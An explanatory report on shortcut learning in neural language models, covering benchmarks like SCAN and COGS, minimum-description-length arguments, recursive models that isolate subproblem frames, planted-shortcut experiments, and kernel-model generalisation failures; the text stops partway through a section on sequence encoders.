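# Shortcut learning in neural language models, and the bottlenecks that make models use the intended structure

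## What a shortcut is, and what structure a model is meant to use

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model fits its training data using a rule its designers didn't intend. The model does well on examples like those it trained on, but fails when an incidental pattern in those examples is missing. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass they stand on and misses a cow on a beach.

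In language models, a shortcut often bypasses a structure that designers want the answer to come from, such as a parse tree, a program assembled from small modules, or a chain of subproblems. Another part of the network usually reads the whole input and may hold enough information to produce the answer by itself, leaving the structure unused. Designers try to prevent this with a bottleneck, a design that limits what information can pass from one part of a model to the next.

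*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of evaluating `add(square(double(2)), 1)` while keeping only the last digit of each result (arithmetic modulo 10). The intended route works from the inside out. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, whose last digit is 6, and adding 1 gives 7. The brackets fix the order, so the expression can equally be described as a tree with `add` at its root, a program of three function calls, or a chain of three subproblems. The intended structure is whichever of these the designers want the model to use to reach the answer.

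### How a model learns to read

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a language model, engineers feed it text cut into tokens (words, pieces of words, digits, brackets) and have it estimate which token comes next. They measure the error, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how to adjust each parameter slightly to reduce it. A network that encodes sentences can learn the same way from a different target, such as a label for the sentence or its translation into another notation. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual method for language-understanding tasks as pre-training on a large body of text and then fine-tuning on a smaller labelled dataset.

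In all these set-ups the error depends only on the output. If the network produces 7 where 7 is correct, the error is small however the network arrived at it. Many models now write out their intermediate steps as text before answering (chain-of-thought), and training on this text teaches the model to produce the 4 and the 6 as well as the 7. But the error for each token still depends only on whether the token is correct, and the model can get a token right for the wrong reason.

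A sequence encoder is a network that turns a string of tokens into vectors (lists of numbers), either one per token or one for the whole string, from which the model computes its answer. A recurrent encoder reads the tokens one at a time and updates a running memory. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) tests a version in which the memory left after the last word represents the entire sentence, and a second recurrent network, the decoder, generates the output from it step by step. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with gates that control how much of the memory each new token overwrites. A convolutional encoder computes each token's new vector from a small window of neighbours, so information travels far only when many layers are stacked. Attention, the main mechanism in the Transformer, computes each token's new vector as a weighted average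 over the tokens it can attend to, near or far, with weights that the network computes from the tokens themselves. A single attention layer can therefore carry information from the 2 in the middle of our expression to the 1 at the end.

After this mixing, a token's vector is a contextual representation. Calling it "the vector for 1" is misleading because it may also hold the 2, the name `double`, or the finished answer. A module that receives only this vector may therefore receive more than the digit 1. Wei (2026), in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, faced this problem when building a parser that works by exchanges between neighbouring words on top of BERT, a widely used pre-trained Transformer encoder. BERT's vectors already carry information about the whole sentence, so the design compresses each vector into one of 32 discrete codes before passing it to the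 parser.

*Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types* (2026) supports this with a theorem that a network with even one standard attention layer over the full input cannot, except at exceptional parameter settings, process two segments of a string independently and then combine the results. Blocking attention between the segments restores the independence but removes the global context that people use full attention to get. The theorem suggests that full attention works against compositional behaviour, but a Transformer could still approximate that behaviour on its training distribution.

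### Two rules for the same sums

Suppose every training expression has the form `add(square(double(a)), c)`, with `c` chosen so that the total always equals the value that `double` returned.

| Expression | `double` returns | `square` returns | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `add(square(double(1)), 8)` | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| `add(square(double(2)), 8)` | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| `add(square(double(3)), 0)` | 6 | 6 | 6 |
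| `add(square(double(4)), 4)` | 8 | 4 | 8 |

Two rules fit this table perfectly. One carries out all three calls, and the other copies whatever `double` returned and ignores the rest. Both rules would also get a thousand more expressions right if we generated them the same way. But if we replace the 8 in the second row with 1, the full calculation gives 7, while the copying rule still gives 4.

Yang and colleagues deliberately put a more elaborate version of this coincidence in the training data of a six-layer Transformer that read full written-out traces. The model scored 100% on new expressions similar to those in training. When they broke the link between the inner value and the answer, accuracy fell to 7.0%, and the model returned the inner value on 92.7% of the expressions, as the copying rule would.

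Most later work builds on the definition of a shortcut given by Geirhos and colleagues. They consider the decision rules that fit the training data, a few of which only memorise it. Among the rules that also work on new examples drawn the same way, a shortcut fails on examples drawn differently, while the intended solution still works. In this report, a shortcut is a rule that fits the training data but differs from the intended rule and fails once the training regularity it relies on is gone. In-distribution accuracy measures success on new examples drawn like the training data, and out-of-distribution accuracy measures success on examples drawn differently.

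Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example with pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A simple fully connected network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. It could also have used shape, as people do, or counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules give the same answer on every in-distribution test picture, so those tests cannot show which one the network learned. Geirhos and colleagues note in a footnote that a convolutional network, by design, could not have used the location shortcut. That design is a simple bottleneck, and it has the usual limitation of blocking one shortcut while leaving another, counting white pixels, available.

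### Local cues and global shortcuts

The best-known shortcuts in language depend on a word or two. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or neither. Du and colleagues report that models tend to answer "contradiction" when a negation word such as "never" or "no" appears. Such shortcuts come partly from how people make the datasets. Crowd workers write many of the hypotheses, and they seem to produce entailed ones by deleting words from the premise, so shared words become a sign of entailment. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) uses test pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, so shared words no longer indicate the answer. For example, "the cat chased the dog" shares all its words with "the dog chased the cat" but does not follow from it.

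Other cues include the position of the answer in a passage and the style of the writing. Geirhos and colleagues describe a dataset of arguments on which BERT could beat chance by using the word "not" as a cue. Relying on shortcuts lowers accuracy when the data change. Du and colleagues report that the smaller standard version of BERT loses more than 20% of its accuracy on out-of-distribution tests of language understanding. Much larger models still rely on shortcuts, though Yuan, Zhao and colleagues found in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* that their reliance on six types of shortcut varies.

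These are local cues, so an experimenter can identify the word, rebalance the data around it, and test again. The copying rule is harder to isolate this way. At the last step of our sum, the only subproblem left is `add(6, 1)`, which doesn't involve the number 4. The model can copy the 4 only because its input includes the whole trace, with calls that finished some steps ago. If the input were only `add(6, 1)`, there would be no 4 to copy. We call this a global shortcut, meaning one that works by reading the whole input or the whole trace, so that the part of the model meant to do the structured work is not needed.

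Some evidence from ordinary text falls between the two. Du and colleagues review experiments in which language models pre-trained on sentences with shuffled words still reached high accuracy after fine-tuning on standard tasks. They think the models succeed mostly by using statistics of which words occur together. Such a model reads the entire sentence but makes little use of its syntax. The result reflects the tasks as much as the models, since a benchmark that a model can nearly solve by treating a sentence as a bag of words gives no training signal in favour of a parse tree.

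### SCAN and COGS

To find out whether a network has learned the rules of a language, researchers keep some combinations of familiar parts out of the training data and test the network on them. Getting these right is called compositional generalisation. It is lexical when a known word appears in a known pattern for the first time, and structural when the pattern is new. If training had shown `double` applied to every digit except 7, then `add(square(double(7)), 1)` would be a lexical test. Calls nested four deep would be a structural test if training had stopped at three.

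Lake and Baroni built SCAN, a miniature language in which a network translates commands into actions, so "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP and "turn left" becomes LTURN. Its thirteen words form 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct translation. Accuracy depends on how the commands are split between training and test. Trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best recurrent network translated 99.8% of the rest correctly. When training commands required at most 22 actions and test commands required 24 to 48, the best score was 20.8%. In the "jump" split, the training set includes "jump" only on its own, but includes the other verbs both alone and in composed commands. The best network correctly translated 1.2% of the test commands, such as "jump twice" and "jump opposite left".

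The same experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump" reached 90.3% accuracy. Lake and Baroni attribute the difference to the outputs: the action LTURN appears in the translations of many other training commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP appears only with the bare command. So the network did well where it had direct evidence of the action in context, which a learner with a rule for "twice" would not need. Even the successful network made odd mistakes, such as translating "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failing on "jump right and turn left".

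A later SCAN split tests models on "jump around right" after training them on those words in other arrangements. Recurrent networks fail there too, according to *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019). Convolutional networks do better, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) cites the finding that their errors are not systematic, which suggests that they have not mastered any of the rules either. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) reversed the task, mapping actions back to commands, and found that models good at SCAN were not necessarily good at the reverse. A high score on one SCAN split is therefore weak evidence of a general ability.

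*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) moved the test closer to English. Its dataset pairs sentences with logical forms, so that "A cat smiled" becomes `cat(x1) AND smile.agent(x2, x1)`, which means that there is a cat and it is the agent of a smiling event. The training set of 24,155 examples has deliberate gaps, and 21 generalisation cases of 1,000 sentences each test them. In one lexical case, "hedgehog" occurs in training only as a subject, and the test uses it as an object ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). In one structural case, phrases like "on the plate" modify only objects in training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate") but modify subjects in the test ("The cake on the table burned"). The other structural cases nest clauses or phrases three to twelve levels deep, while the training examples go no deeper than two.

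Wei counts 18 of the 21 cases in COGS as lexical and three as structural, so a model that failed every structural sentence could still score 86% overall. In Kim and Linzen's experiments, networks that were nearly perfect in-distribution scored 16–35% on the COGS generalisation set, and close to zero on the structural cases. A successor dataset, SLOG, adds 17 structural categories.

A failure on SCAN or COGS shows that the network did not learn the intended rule, but not what it learned instead. To find that out, an experimenter has to build a regularity into the training data, break it in the test data, and check whether the wrong answers still follow it, as Yang and colleagues did with the copied value.

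### Shortcuts relative to an intended rule

All of this assumes that someone knows the intended rule. Searching the data for suspicious correlations would avoid that requirement. Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed a criterion for such a search in 2021. They argued that in a language-understanding task, every simple correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, because context can always reverse what the word contributes. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) examines this idea with a toy grammar for sentences like "The pizza was not too greasy". Each sentence has a topic, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. The sentiment label depends only on the verb and the adjective.

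Correlations still arise in all three places. The grammar generates positive pizza sentences and negative sushi sentences with probability (1+α)/4 each, and the opposite pairings with probability (1−α)/4 each. At α = 0.6, 80% of pizza sentences are positive, so "pizza" predicts the label, even though replacing "pizza" with "sushi" would never change the label.

Two more probabilities, β₊ and β₋, control negation. A positive sentence has a plain verb and a positive adjective with probability β₊, and otherwise has a negated verb and a negative adjective ("wasn't disappointing"). A negative sentence has a plain verb and a negative adjective with probability β₋, and otherwise has a negated verb and a positive adjective ("wasn't delicious"). The verb alone predicts the label unless β₊ equals β₋, and the adjective alone predicts it unless β₊ equals 1−β₋.

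All three correlations vanish only when α is 0 and both βs are one half, which no natural dataset will satisfy. Even then, changing "was" to "wasn't" still flips the label. A word can therefore correlate with the label without affecting it, or the reverse. A search for correlations would flag both "delicious" and "pizza", and telling which is harmless requires knowing what the task is about. Negation's correlation with the label "contradiction" did much to start the worry about shortcuts in language. But in Eisenstein's grammar negation helps determine the label, and neither the correlational test nor the causal one gives a reason to treat it differently from the adjective.

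Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". The table of sums above is an example, because every row is also correct training data for the task "report what `double` returned". For a designer who wanted that, copying the returned value is the intended rule and the full calculation is the shortcut. The full calculation fits every row, but it gives 7 instead of 4 when the last number changes to 1.

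## Why training prefers the shortcut, and what hiding part of the input changes

The copying rule and the full calculation both fit every row in the table of sums, so the learner must have its own preference between them. Yang and colleagues explain that preference by simplicity. They imagine a learner that always picks the shortest rule that fits its data, and work out which rule it picks when it can read the whole trace and when it can read only the current subproblem.

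### Measuring the length of a rule

The description length of a rule is the number of bits needed to write it in a fixed code. The code can be, for example, a programming language or a file format for a network's parameters, as long as the sum of 2⁻ᴸ over all rules is at most 1, where L is the length of each rule's description. Short descriptions are therefore scarce, since at most 1,024 rules can have descriptions of ten bits or fewer.

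The idealised learner looks at all the rules that agree with every training example and returns the one with the shortest description. Statisticians call this principle minimum description length. It comes with a guarantee. If the learner sees n examples drawn independently from one distribution, then with probability at least 1−δ its error rate on new examples from that distribution is at most

(L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

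where L is the length of the rule it picked. For a rule of 1,000 bits, with δ = 0.05 and 10,000 examples, the top of the fraction is 693 + 3, and the error rate is at most about 7%. With 100,000 examples it is at most 0.7%.

The proof starts with one rule that is wrong on a fraction p of inputs. The probability that it makes no mistakes on n training examples is (1−p)ⁿ, which is at most e⁻ᵖⁿ. If p is above the bound, this probability is less than δ × 2⁻ᴸ. The terms 2⁻ᴸ add up to at most 1 over all rules, so the probability that any rule with p above the bound makes no mistakes on the training examples is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is at most δ.

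The intended rule also fits the data, so the learner never picks a longer rule. If the intended rule takes 1,000 bits, the guarantee of at most 7% error holds for whatever the learner picks, including a shortcut. A 50-bit shortcut gets a better guarantee, about 0.4%. These guarantees cover only examples drawn from the same distribution as the training data, where the shortcut works.

### When a list is shorter than a rule

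Suppose the task is to recognise strings of the form 0ⁿ1ⁿ, a block of 0s followed by a block of 1s of the same length. The training set contains all 31 strings of up to four symbols, including the empty string. Only 01 and 0011 have the right form. The intended rule has to check the order of the symbols and compare the lengths of the two blocks. A cruder rule that accepts only 01 and 0011 is also right on all 31 strings. In many codes it is shorter than the intended rule, so the shortest-rule learner picks it and then wrongly rejects 000111.

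With long enough training strings, the general rule would become shorter than the list, which would change the outcome. If the training set contained every string of up to twenty symbols, the list would need ten strings totalling 110 symbols, while the general rule would stay the same length. The point at which the rule becomes shorter depends on the code used to write both. In a language with a built-in test for equal blocks, the general rule would be shorter from the start.

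More data does not help with some shortcuts. Yang and colleagues also describe a task on graphs (networks of nodes joined by edges) with two marked nodes. In the positive training examples, the nodes are at opposite points of one cycle, and in the negative ones they are on two separate cycles. The intended rule measures the distance around the cycle. Checking whether the two nodes are connected is simpler and gives the right answer on every training graph, so adding more graphs of this kind would not rule it out.

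Both of these shortcuts are right on every training example, which is rare in natural data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) allows for imperfect rules by adding to a rule's length the extra bits that its errors make necessary on each training example. With made-up numbers, suppose a rule based on colour takes 100 bits and its errors add 0.2 bits per example, while a rule based on shape takes 1,000 bits and adds none. The colour rule has the smaller total up to 4,500 examples, and the shape rule does after that.

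They tested this on images of handwritten digits, where the label depends on whether the digit is smaller or greater than 5. The colour of the digit correlates with the label, and a watermark at the edge of the image reveals which of several sources it came from. As the amount of training data grew, the networks moved from one feature to another in the predicted order. With enough data, they memorised the watermarks, because a rule that combines the watermarks with the other features predicts the training labels better than shape does. That rule can fail on images from a new source.

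The same calculation explains why training favors copying the value in the planted-shortcut experiment. The copied value matches the answer on every training expression, so the longer rule has no errors to correct, and adding more data of the same kind would not change this.

### Gradient descent and the simpler rule

Gradient descent trains a network by making repeated small adjustments to its parameters, leaving its size fixed, rather than by listing rules and choosing the shortest. Yang and colleagues define a rule's length as the number of bits needed to describe the smallest network that computes it, counting a code for the architecture and a fixed number of bits for each parameter. The network they train has about 10.65 million parameters, or about 170 million bits at 16 bits each. With 300,000 examples, a description that long puts the bound far above 100%, which makes it useless.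 The argument therefore holds only if gradient descent in a large network favours rules that a much smaller network could compute. The experiments test this assumption only indirectly, because they measure accuracy rather than description length.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) prioritizes a shortcut when training a simple two-layer network. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s. The label is the XOR of the first two entries, meaning it depends on whether they differ. The third entry is the shortcut, which agrees with the label in most examples, and the remaining entries are noise. The network can use the third entry with a single weighted sum, but to compute XOR it must combine two entries that are each uninformative alone.

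Under ordinary gradient descent, the weights on the third entry grow exponentially. The network soon classifies most examples confidently and correctly, so those examples produce little error to learn from, and the weights for XOR remain small. LaBonte and Muthukumar consider what happens as inputs get longer and examples where the third entry disagrees with the label become rarer. Accuracy approaches 0% on these exceptions and 100% on the rest, even with about as many training examples as the network would need to learn XOR if the third entry were noise.

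LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that when exceptions make up a constant share of the data, the network does eventually learn XOR, though it keeps the shortcut in a separate group of neurons. This agrees with Marty and colleagues' account, in which exceptions make the longer rule worth its length. But the proof covers only one small network and one pair of rules, and a Transformer reading traces could behave differently.

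### Hiding finished calls

If the learner will take a simpler rule whenever one fits, a designer can try to put the simpler rule out of reach. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, built what they call a recursive model, which works on one subproblem at a time. When the network writes a call, the program around it opens a new context containing only that subproblem and runs the same network there. When the network returns an answer, the program discards the new context, adds the answer to the context that made the call, and carries on from there. Each of these contexts is a frame. For `add(square(double(2)), 1)` the frames look like this, leaving out the markers for calls and returns:

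| What the network reads | What it does |
|---|---|
| `add(square(double(2)), 1)` | calls `square(double(2))` |
| `square(double(2))` | calls `double(2)` |
| `double(2)` | returns 4 |
| `square(double(2))`, with argument 4 | returns 6 |
| `add(square(double(2)), 1)`, with arguments 6 and 1 | returns 7 |

By the last row, the 4 that `double` returned is no longer in the frame. Isolation hides the results of finished calls but leaves the written expression, including `double(2)`, so the network could in principle recalculate the 4. Having to recalculate it removes most of the advantage of copying.

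Yang and colleagues describe such restrictions with an observation function, Π. It takes the full sequence x produced so far and gives the visible context Π(x), the part the predictor may read. Applying it twice must give the same result as applying it once, so Π(Π(x)) = Π(x). For ordinary chain-of-thought, Π gives the whole sequence. For a sliding-window model, it gives the most recent part. For a recursive model, it gives the currently open frame, which it finds by replaying the calls and returns.

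A rule is invariant under Π if it gives the same answer to a training sequence as to any other sequence with the same visible context. A rule that reads only the visible context is always invariant, because its input is the same for both sequences. So if an invariant rule is correct on the training data, it is also correct on every new sequence whose visible context appeared in training. For example, a recursive model that has learned to return 4 in the frame `double(2)` will do so inside any larger expression.

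### What full visibility costs on familiar data

A model that reads the whole input has many more rules to choose from, but the bound suggests that it doesn't need far more data. If all the rules in a set have the same length, making the set a million times larger adds only about 20 bits to each rule. In the case with 10,000 training examples, this raises the error bound by 0.14 percentage points.

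Yang and colleagues show that the intended rule stays short in the larger set. They construct a full-trace Transformer that imitates a recursive one. It keeps a running count of opened and closed calls to identify each token's frame. It then subtracts a large penalty from the attention scores of tokens outside the current frame, so that they have no influence, and otherwise does the same calculation as the recursive model. This takes a fixed number of extra layers and multiplies the number of parameters by at most a constant. The construction assumes idealised attention that attends only to the highest-scoring positions, and a network that can multiply two of its internal values.

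So a rule that takes L bits for single frames takes at most C × L + C₀ bits for full traces, where C and C₀ do not depend on the task. If C were 3 and C₀ were negligible, the full-trace learner would need about three times as many examples for the same guarantee, which is a modest increase given that nobody has to tailor the model to the task.

The experiments fit this prediction. Yang and colleagues generated expressions from a library of 21 functions, three of which call themselves, so a short expression can require a very long calculation. They trained two six-layer Transformers on the same expressions, one on full traces and the other on single frames. For example, `add(sum_of_squares(2,3), double(4))` gives the first model one trace of 100 tokens and the second model eleven separate frames. The frame-by-frame model needed fewer expressions to become accurate, but the full-trace model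 caught up as the training set grew, and both ended up nearly perfect on new expressions of the same kind. The full-trace model was slightly better at predicting individual tokens.

### A shorter full-trace rule depends on its surroundings

The extra freedom can do harm outside the training distribution. Yang and colleagues prove that a full-trace rule that fits the training data cannot be invariant if it is shorter than every rule that fits the same data while reading only the visible context.

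Suppose f's answer depended only on the visible context. Once a training sequence x has been cut down to its visible context Π(x), cutting it down again changes nothing, so x and Π(x) have the same visible context and f must give both the same answer. That answer is correct because f fits the training data, so f still gets every training example right when it reads only the visible contexts. But then f is a rule for visible contexts that fits the data and is shorter than g, which contradicts our choice of g as the shortest such rule. So for at least one training sequence, f gives the right answer when it reads the full sequence and a different answer when it reads only the visible context.

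The model fails on a subproblem it has already solved in training, even though only the surrounding text has changed. The copying rule fails this way because the last frame alone contains nothing to copy.

The theorem applies only if a shorter full-trace rule exists, and it does not show that one exists for any particular task. It also guarantees only one failure, which might be rare in practice. A full-trace learner can also go wrong when the rules are equally long, for example by breaking the tie in favour of a rule that depends on the surroundings.

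The theorem does not rule out a milder remedy, which is to add every frame to the full-trace model's training data as a separate example. Any full-trace rule that fits this data would have to answer the isolated frames correctly too, so it could not be shorter than the shortest frame rule. But the model could still learn to solve a subproblem when it appears alone and copy whenever there is something to copy. Training on only isolated frames prevents this, because the model never reads the surrounding trace.

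### Longer traces

Yang and colleagues trained the two models only on expressions whose traces had at most 595 tokens, then tested them on expressions with longer traces.

| Trace length, as a multiple of 595 tokens | Full-trace accuracy | Frame-by-frame accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1–1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25–1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5–2 | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| 2–2.5 | 10.6% | 98.6% |
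| 2.5–3 | 6.2% | 95.7% |
| 3–5 | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| over 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

Most answers are single digits, so the full-trace model soon did no better than guessing. When expressions were nested more deeply than in training, its accuracy also fell, though more gradually, while the frame-by-frame model stayed accurate.

A shortcut need not be the cause of this very large difference. Both models learn a separate vector for each token position. On a trace twice as long as any in training, the full-trace model has to use position vectors it has never used before. The frame-by-frame model restarts its position count in each frame, so it mostly stays within familiar positions. The full-trace model could fail for this reason alone, without having learned a wrong rule about arithmetic. Yang and colleagues note that the length results do not show what the full-trace model learned.

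### Six planted shortcuts

The stronger evidence comes from six tests with planted signals, including the copied value from the previous section. The shortcut rate is the share of test expressions for which the full-trace model still gives the signal as its answer, even though the signal no longer tracks the correct answer.

| Planted signal | Full-trace accuracy | Shortcut rate | Frame-by-frame accuracy |
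|---|---|---|---|
| Value returned by a deep call | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| Value hidden inside a helper call | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| Sum of the first three values returned inside an argument | 10.3% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| Sum of the last three values returned inside an argument | 1.0% | 79.7% | 99.7% |
| Sum of the positions at which inner calls return 0 | 14.7% | 69.7% | 97.0% |
| Whether the answer stands at an even or odd position | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

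The third test, for example, uses an expression that adds two arguments. Suppose the first three calls inside the first argument return 2, 5 and 4, which add up to 11, or 1 modulo 10, and the whole argument equals 8. In training, the second argument is then always 3, so the correct answer, 8 + 3 = 11, is also 1 modulo 10. In the test, the second argument is arbitrary, but the full-trace model usually still answered with the sum of the three inner values.

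If the full-trace model's mistakes were unrelated to the signal, they would match a one-digit signal about one time in ten. The last test has a yes-or-no answer, and there the link between position and answer is reversed. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy, so 9.7% means the model was following the position. In two of the other tests, the model had learned something messier than the planted rule, because at least 15% of its answers in the position-sum test, and 19% in the test with the last three values, were neither correct nor equal to the signal.

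Isolation also had a drawback in the test with the helper call, where the frame-by-frame model reached only 90.3% on expressions like those in training, compared with 99.7% for the full-trace model.

Yang and colleagues also tried variants, left out of the table, that show two problems to avoid when designing a bottleneck. In the copied-value test, the frame receives the hidden value only after it has been squared twice modulo 10. This turns 2, 4, 6 and 8 all into 6, so the frame doesn't reveal which of them the value was. When a reversible operation replaced the squarings, the frame still encoded the hidden value, and the frame-by-frame model could learn the same shortcut. Such leakage would be much harder to prevent if an encoder had mixed the whole trace into each token's vector before the trace was cut into frames. In another variant, the frame didn't contain enough information to determine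 the correct answer, so the model could fail even without a shortcut. The six tests in the table avoid both problems by design, so they are evidence of what isolation does when the frame boundaries are in the right place.

### Someone has to choose the frames

In these experiments, a program runs each expression correctly, marks every call and return, and uses those marks to divide the training data into frames. The model learns to fill in the frames and never has to discover the boundaries itself. Questions in ordinary language usually have no such program, and a bad division could hide information that a step needs.

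The guarantee also covers only frames that the model has seen in training. Isolation gives the model no special help in generalising to new ones. This matters for the drop to 76.4% on the longest traces, because some of the long test expressions need frames wider than 115 tokens, the widest in training. When Yang and colleagues removed those expressions, accuracy rose to 85.0%.

Much of the remaining error may come from occasional mistakes on individual frames, which add up over a long trace. If long traces have about as many frames per token as the 100-token example, a trace of more than 2,975 tokens (five times 595) has over 300 frames. If a single mistake makes the answer wrong, getting 85% of such traces right requires about 99.95% accuracy on each frame.

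On a harder task, isolation helped, but the recursive model still failed on most searches longer than those in training. Yang, Srebro and Li trained small Transformers to decide whether a player can force a win in Go on a 4×4 board, by reproducing the search of an exact solver. Each subproblem is a board position, and only "win" or "lose" passes back to the position before it. On the longer searches, the recursive model reproduced the whole trace correctly in 38.5% of cases and the full-trace model in 1.0%. A third model, which kept a single context but could erase finished work from it, did so in 5.6%.

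The Go experiment also shows that final answers can be misleading. On positions like those in training, the full-trace model named the right outcome 96.9% of the time. When Yang, Srebro and Li counted only answers with a valid proof, that figure fell to 81.6%. For the recursive model, the figure fell from 99.2% to 96.9%.

Their other task was satisfiability, which means deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets a list of constraints. They fine-tuned a pre-trained model and showed the original problem in every frame, so that the model could see the overall goal while working on each subproblem. The model got 95% of medium problems right, but only 64% of hard ones, which it had not trained on. Guessing would get 50% of the hard ones right. Including the original problem also weakens the isolation, because the model can see any misleading pattern in it at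 every step.

The erasing method did better in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which used it to train a small Transformer to execute programs in a simplified programming language. After training on randomly generated programs, the model correctly ran programs written by people, including binary addition and multiplication. The random training data may partly explain this result, since a coincidental pattern is unlikely to hold across thousands of arbitrary programs.

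### Leaks and shortcuts in kernel models

In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) studied kernel models. These models keep the representation of the input fixed, and training adjusts only a final weighted sum. Their prediction for a new input therefore depends on how similar that input is to each training input. Very wide neural networks can behave like this because their internal representations barely change during training.

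In Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory, every input consists of a few components, such as a colour and a shape, and the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. They prove that on a new combination, a model of this kind can only add up values it has assigned to the components and to any partial combinations that occurred in training, even though this setup should be the best case for handling new combinations.

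A sum of this kind cannot solve some tasks. Suppose the task is to tell whether two items belong to the same class, where A and B form one class and C and D another. For pairs the model has not seen, its output is one value for the first item plus one value for the second. The outputs for (A, B) and (C, D) should be positive, and those for (A, D) and (C, B) negative. But the first two outputs add up the same four values as the last two, so the two totals are equal, when one should be positive and the other negative. The model can fit any training set for this task and still be unable to generalize to new pairs.

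Even where a correct sum exists, training may not find it. Suppose a model is trained to add two numbers between −4 and 4, which it receives only as symbols. The training set contains all pairs in which at least one number is 0. The representation has features for each single number and for each pair. Gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest weights, which spreads the answer over all the features that can contribute to it. For the pair (3, 0), the feature for the number 3 therefore contributes part of the answer 3, and the feature for that pair contributes another part.

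On a new pair such as (3, 3) the pair feature has learned nothing, and its share of the answer is missing. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a "memorization leak". They derive that the model's output is the true sum multiplied by

m = pS / (1 + (p−2)S)

where p is how many numbers appear in training together with every other number, and S measures how strongly the representation encodes each of the two components. If it encodes only single components, S is ½ and m is 1. With S = 0.4 and only the number 0 paired with everything, m is ⅔, so the model gives 4 for 3 + 3. If three numbers are paired with everything, m rises to 0.86.

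The other failure is a "shortcut bias". The input has a context and two features, and the context determines which feature decides the category. The hardest version omits from training every combination in which the first feature points to category 2 and the second to category 1. In the remaining inputs, context 1 goes with category 1 two-thirds of the time, and context 2 goes with category 2 equally often. A model can therefore get two-thirds of the training data right from the context alone and memorise the rest. For the missing combinations, the correct answer is always the opposite of the one the context suggests. The kernel models scored either 100% or 0% on them, depending on how strongly the representation encoded pairs of components compared with single ones. In a network with random weights, this relative strength depends on details such as the number of layers.

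Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained convolutional networks, residual networks (a deeper type of convolutional network) and vision Transformers on image versions of both tasks. The networks underestimated new sums by a roughly constant factor, which moved closer to 1 with more training combinations, as the formula predicts. On the hardest context task, the networks did worse than chance. The theory gives no numerical bounds for such networks, and Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test it on large language models or on sequences of varying length.

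In both accounts, a model that can represent the intended rule and fits the training data perfectly may still have learned something else. What it learns depends on which solution is simplest given its input. The failures are also similar, with the pair features acting like the list of accepted strings and the context acting like the copied value. But the shortest-rule learner uses a single rule, while the kernel model blends several, so the kernel model can give 4 for 3 + 3, which is neither the intended answer nor a memorised one.

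Hiding the misleading information can help in our sum but not in the context task. The model doesn't need the 4 in our sum for the last step, so a designer can safely remove it. In the context task, the misleading information is the context itself, which the model needs to know which feature counts, so any observation function that hides it makes the task unsolvable. Adding more of the missing combinations to the training data does work. In an easier version of the task, where the context predicts only 9/16 of the training answers, a much wider range of the kernel models learn the intended rule.

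## How a strong sequence encoder makes the structure redundant

Yang and colleagues cut each trace into frames before their network processed it. Models of ordinary language usually run a sequence encoder over the whole sentence first, then apply the tree or graph to its output. An edge between two words can then carry information that the receiving word's contextual representation already contains.

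### What an edge can add

The German sentence "Er hörte nach zwanzig Jahren auf" means "He stopped after twenty years". The verb "hörte" alone means "heard", but with the "auf" at the end it means "stopped". Suppose a translation model contains a graph that links each word to another word, its head, and mixes the head's vector into the word's own. An edge from "hörte" to "auf" then combines the two parts of the verb before translation begins.

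How much the edge helps depends on the encoder. The simplest encoder gives each word a fixed vector, its embedding, plus a code for its position. The resulting vector for "hörte" contains nothing about "auf", so the edge adds that information. A convolutional encoder with a five-word window centred on "hörte" reaches only as far as "zwanzig", so the edge is still useful. A bidirectional LSTM reads the sentence once in each direction and joins the results. Its vector for "hörte" can already contain information about "auf", in which case the edge only duplicates it.

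The training signal for the edge shrinks as well. Suppose word i gives each candidate head j a weight a_ij, and the weights sum to 1. The model computes them from adjustable scores λ_ij with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. If E is the error, backpropagation gives the slope for each score as

∂E/∂λ_ij = a_ij × (g_ij − ḡ_i)

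Here g_ij is the rate at which the error changes as more of j's vector flows into word i, and ḡ_i is the weighted average of these rates over all candidates. A score therefore changes only if its head helps more or less than the average candidate.

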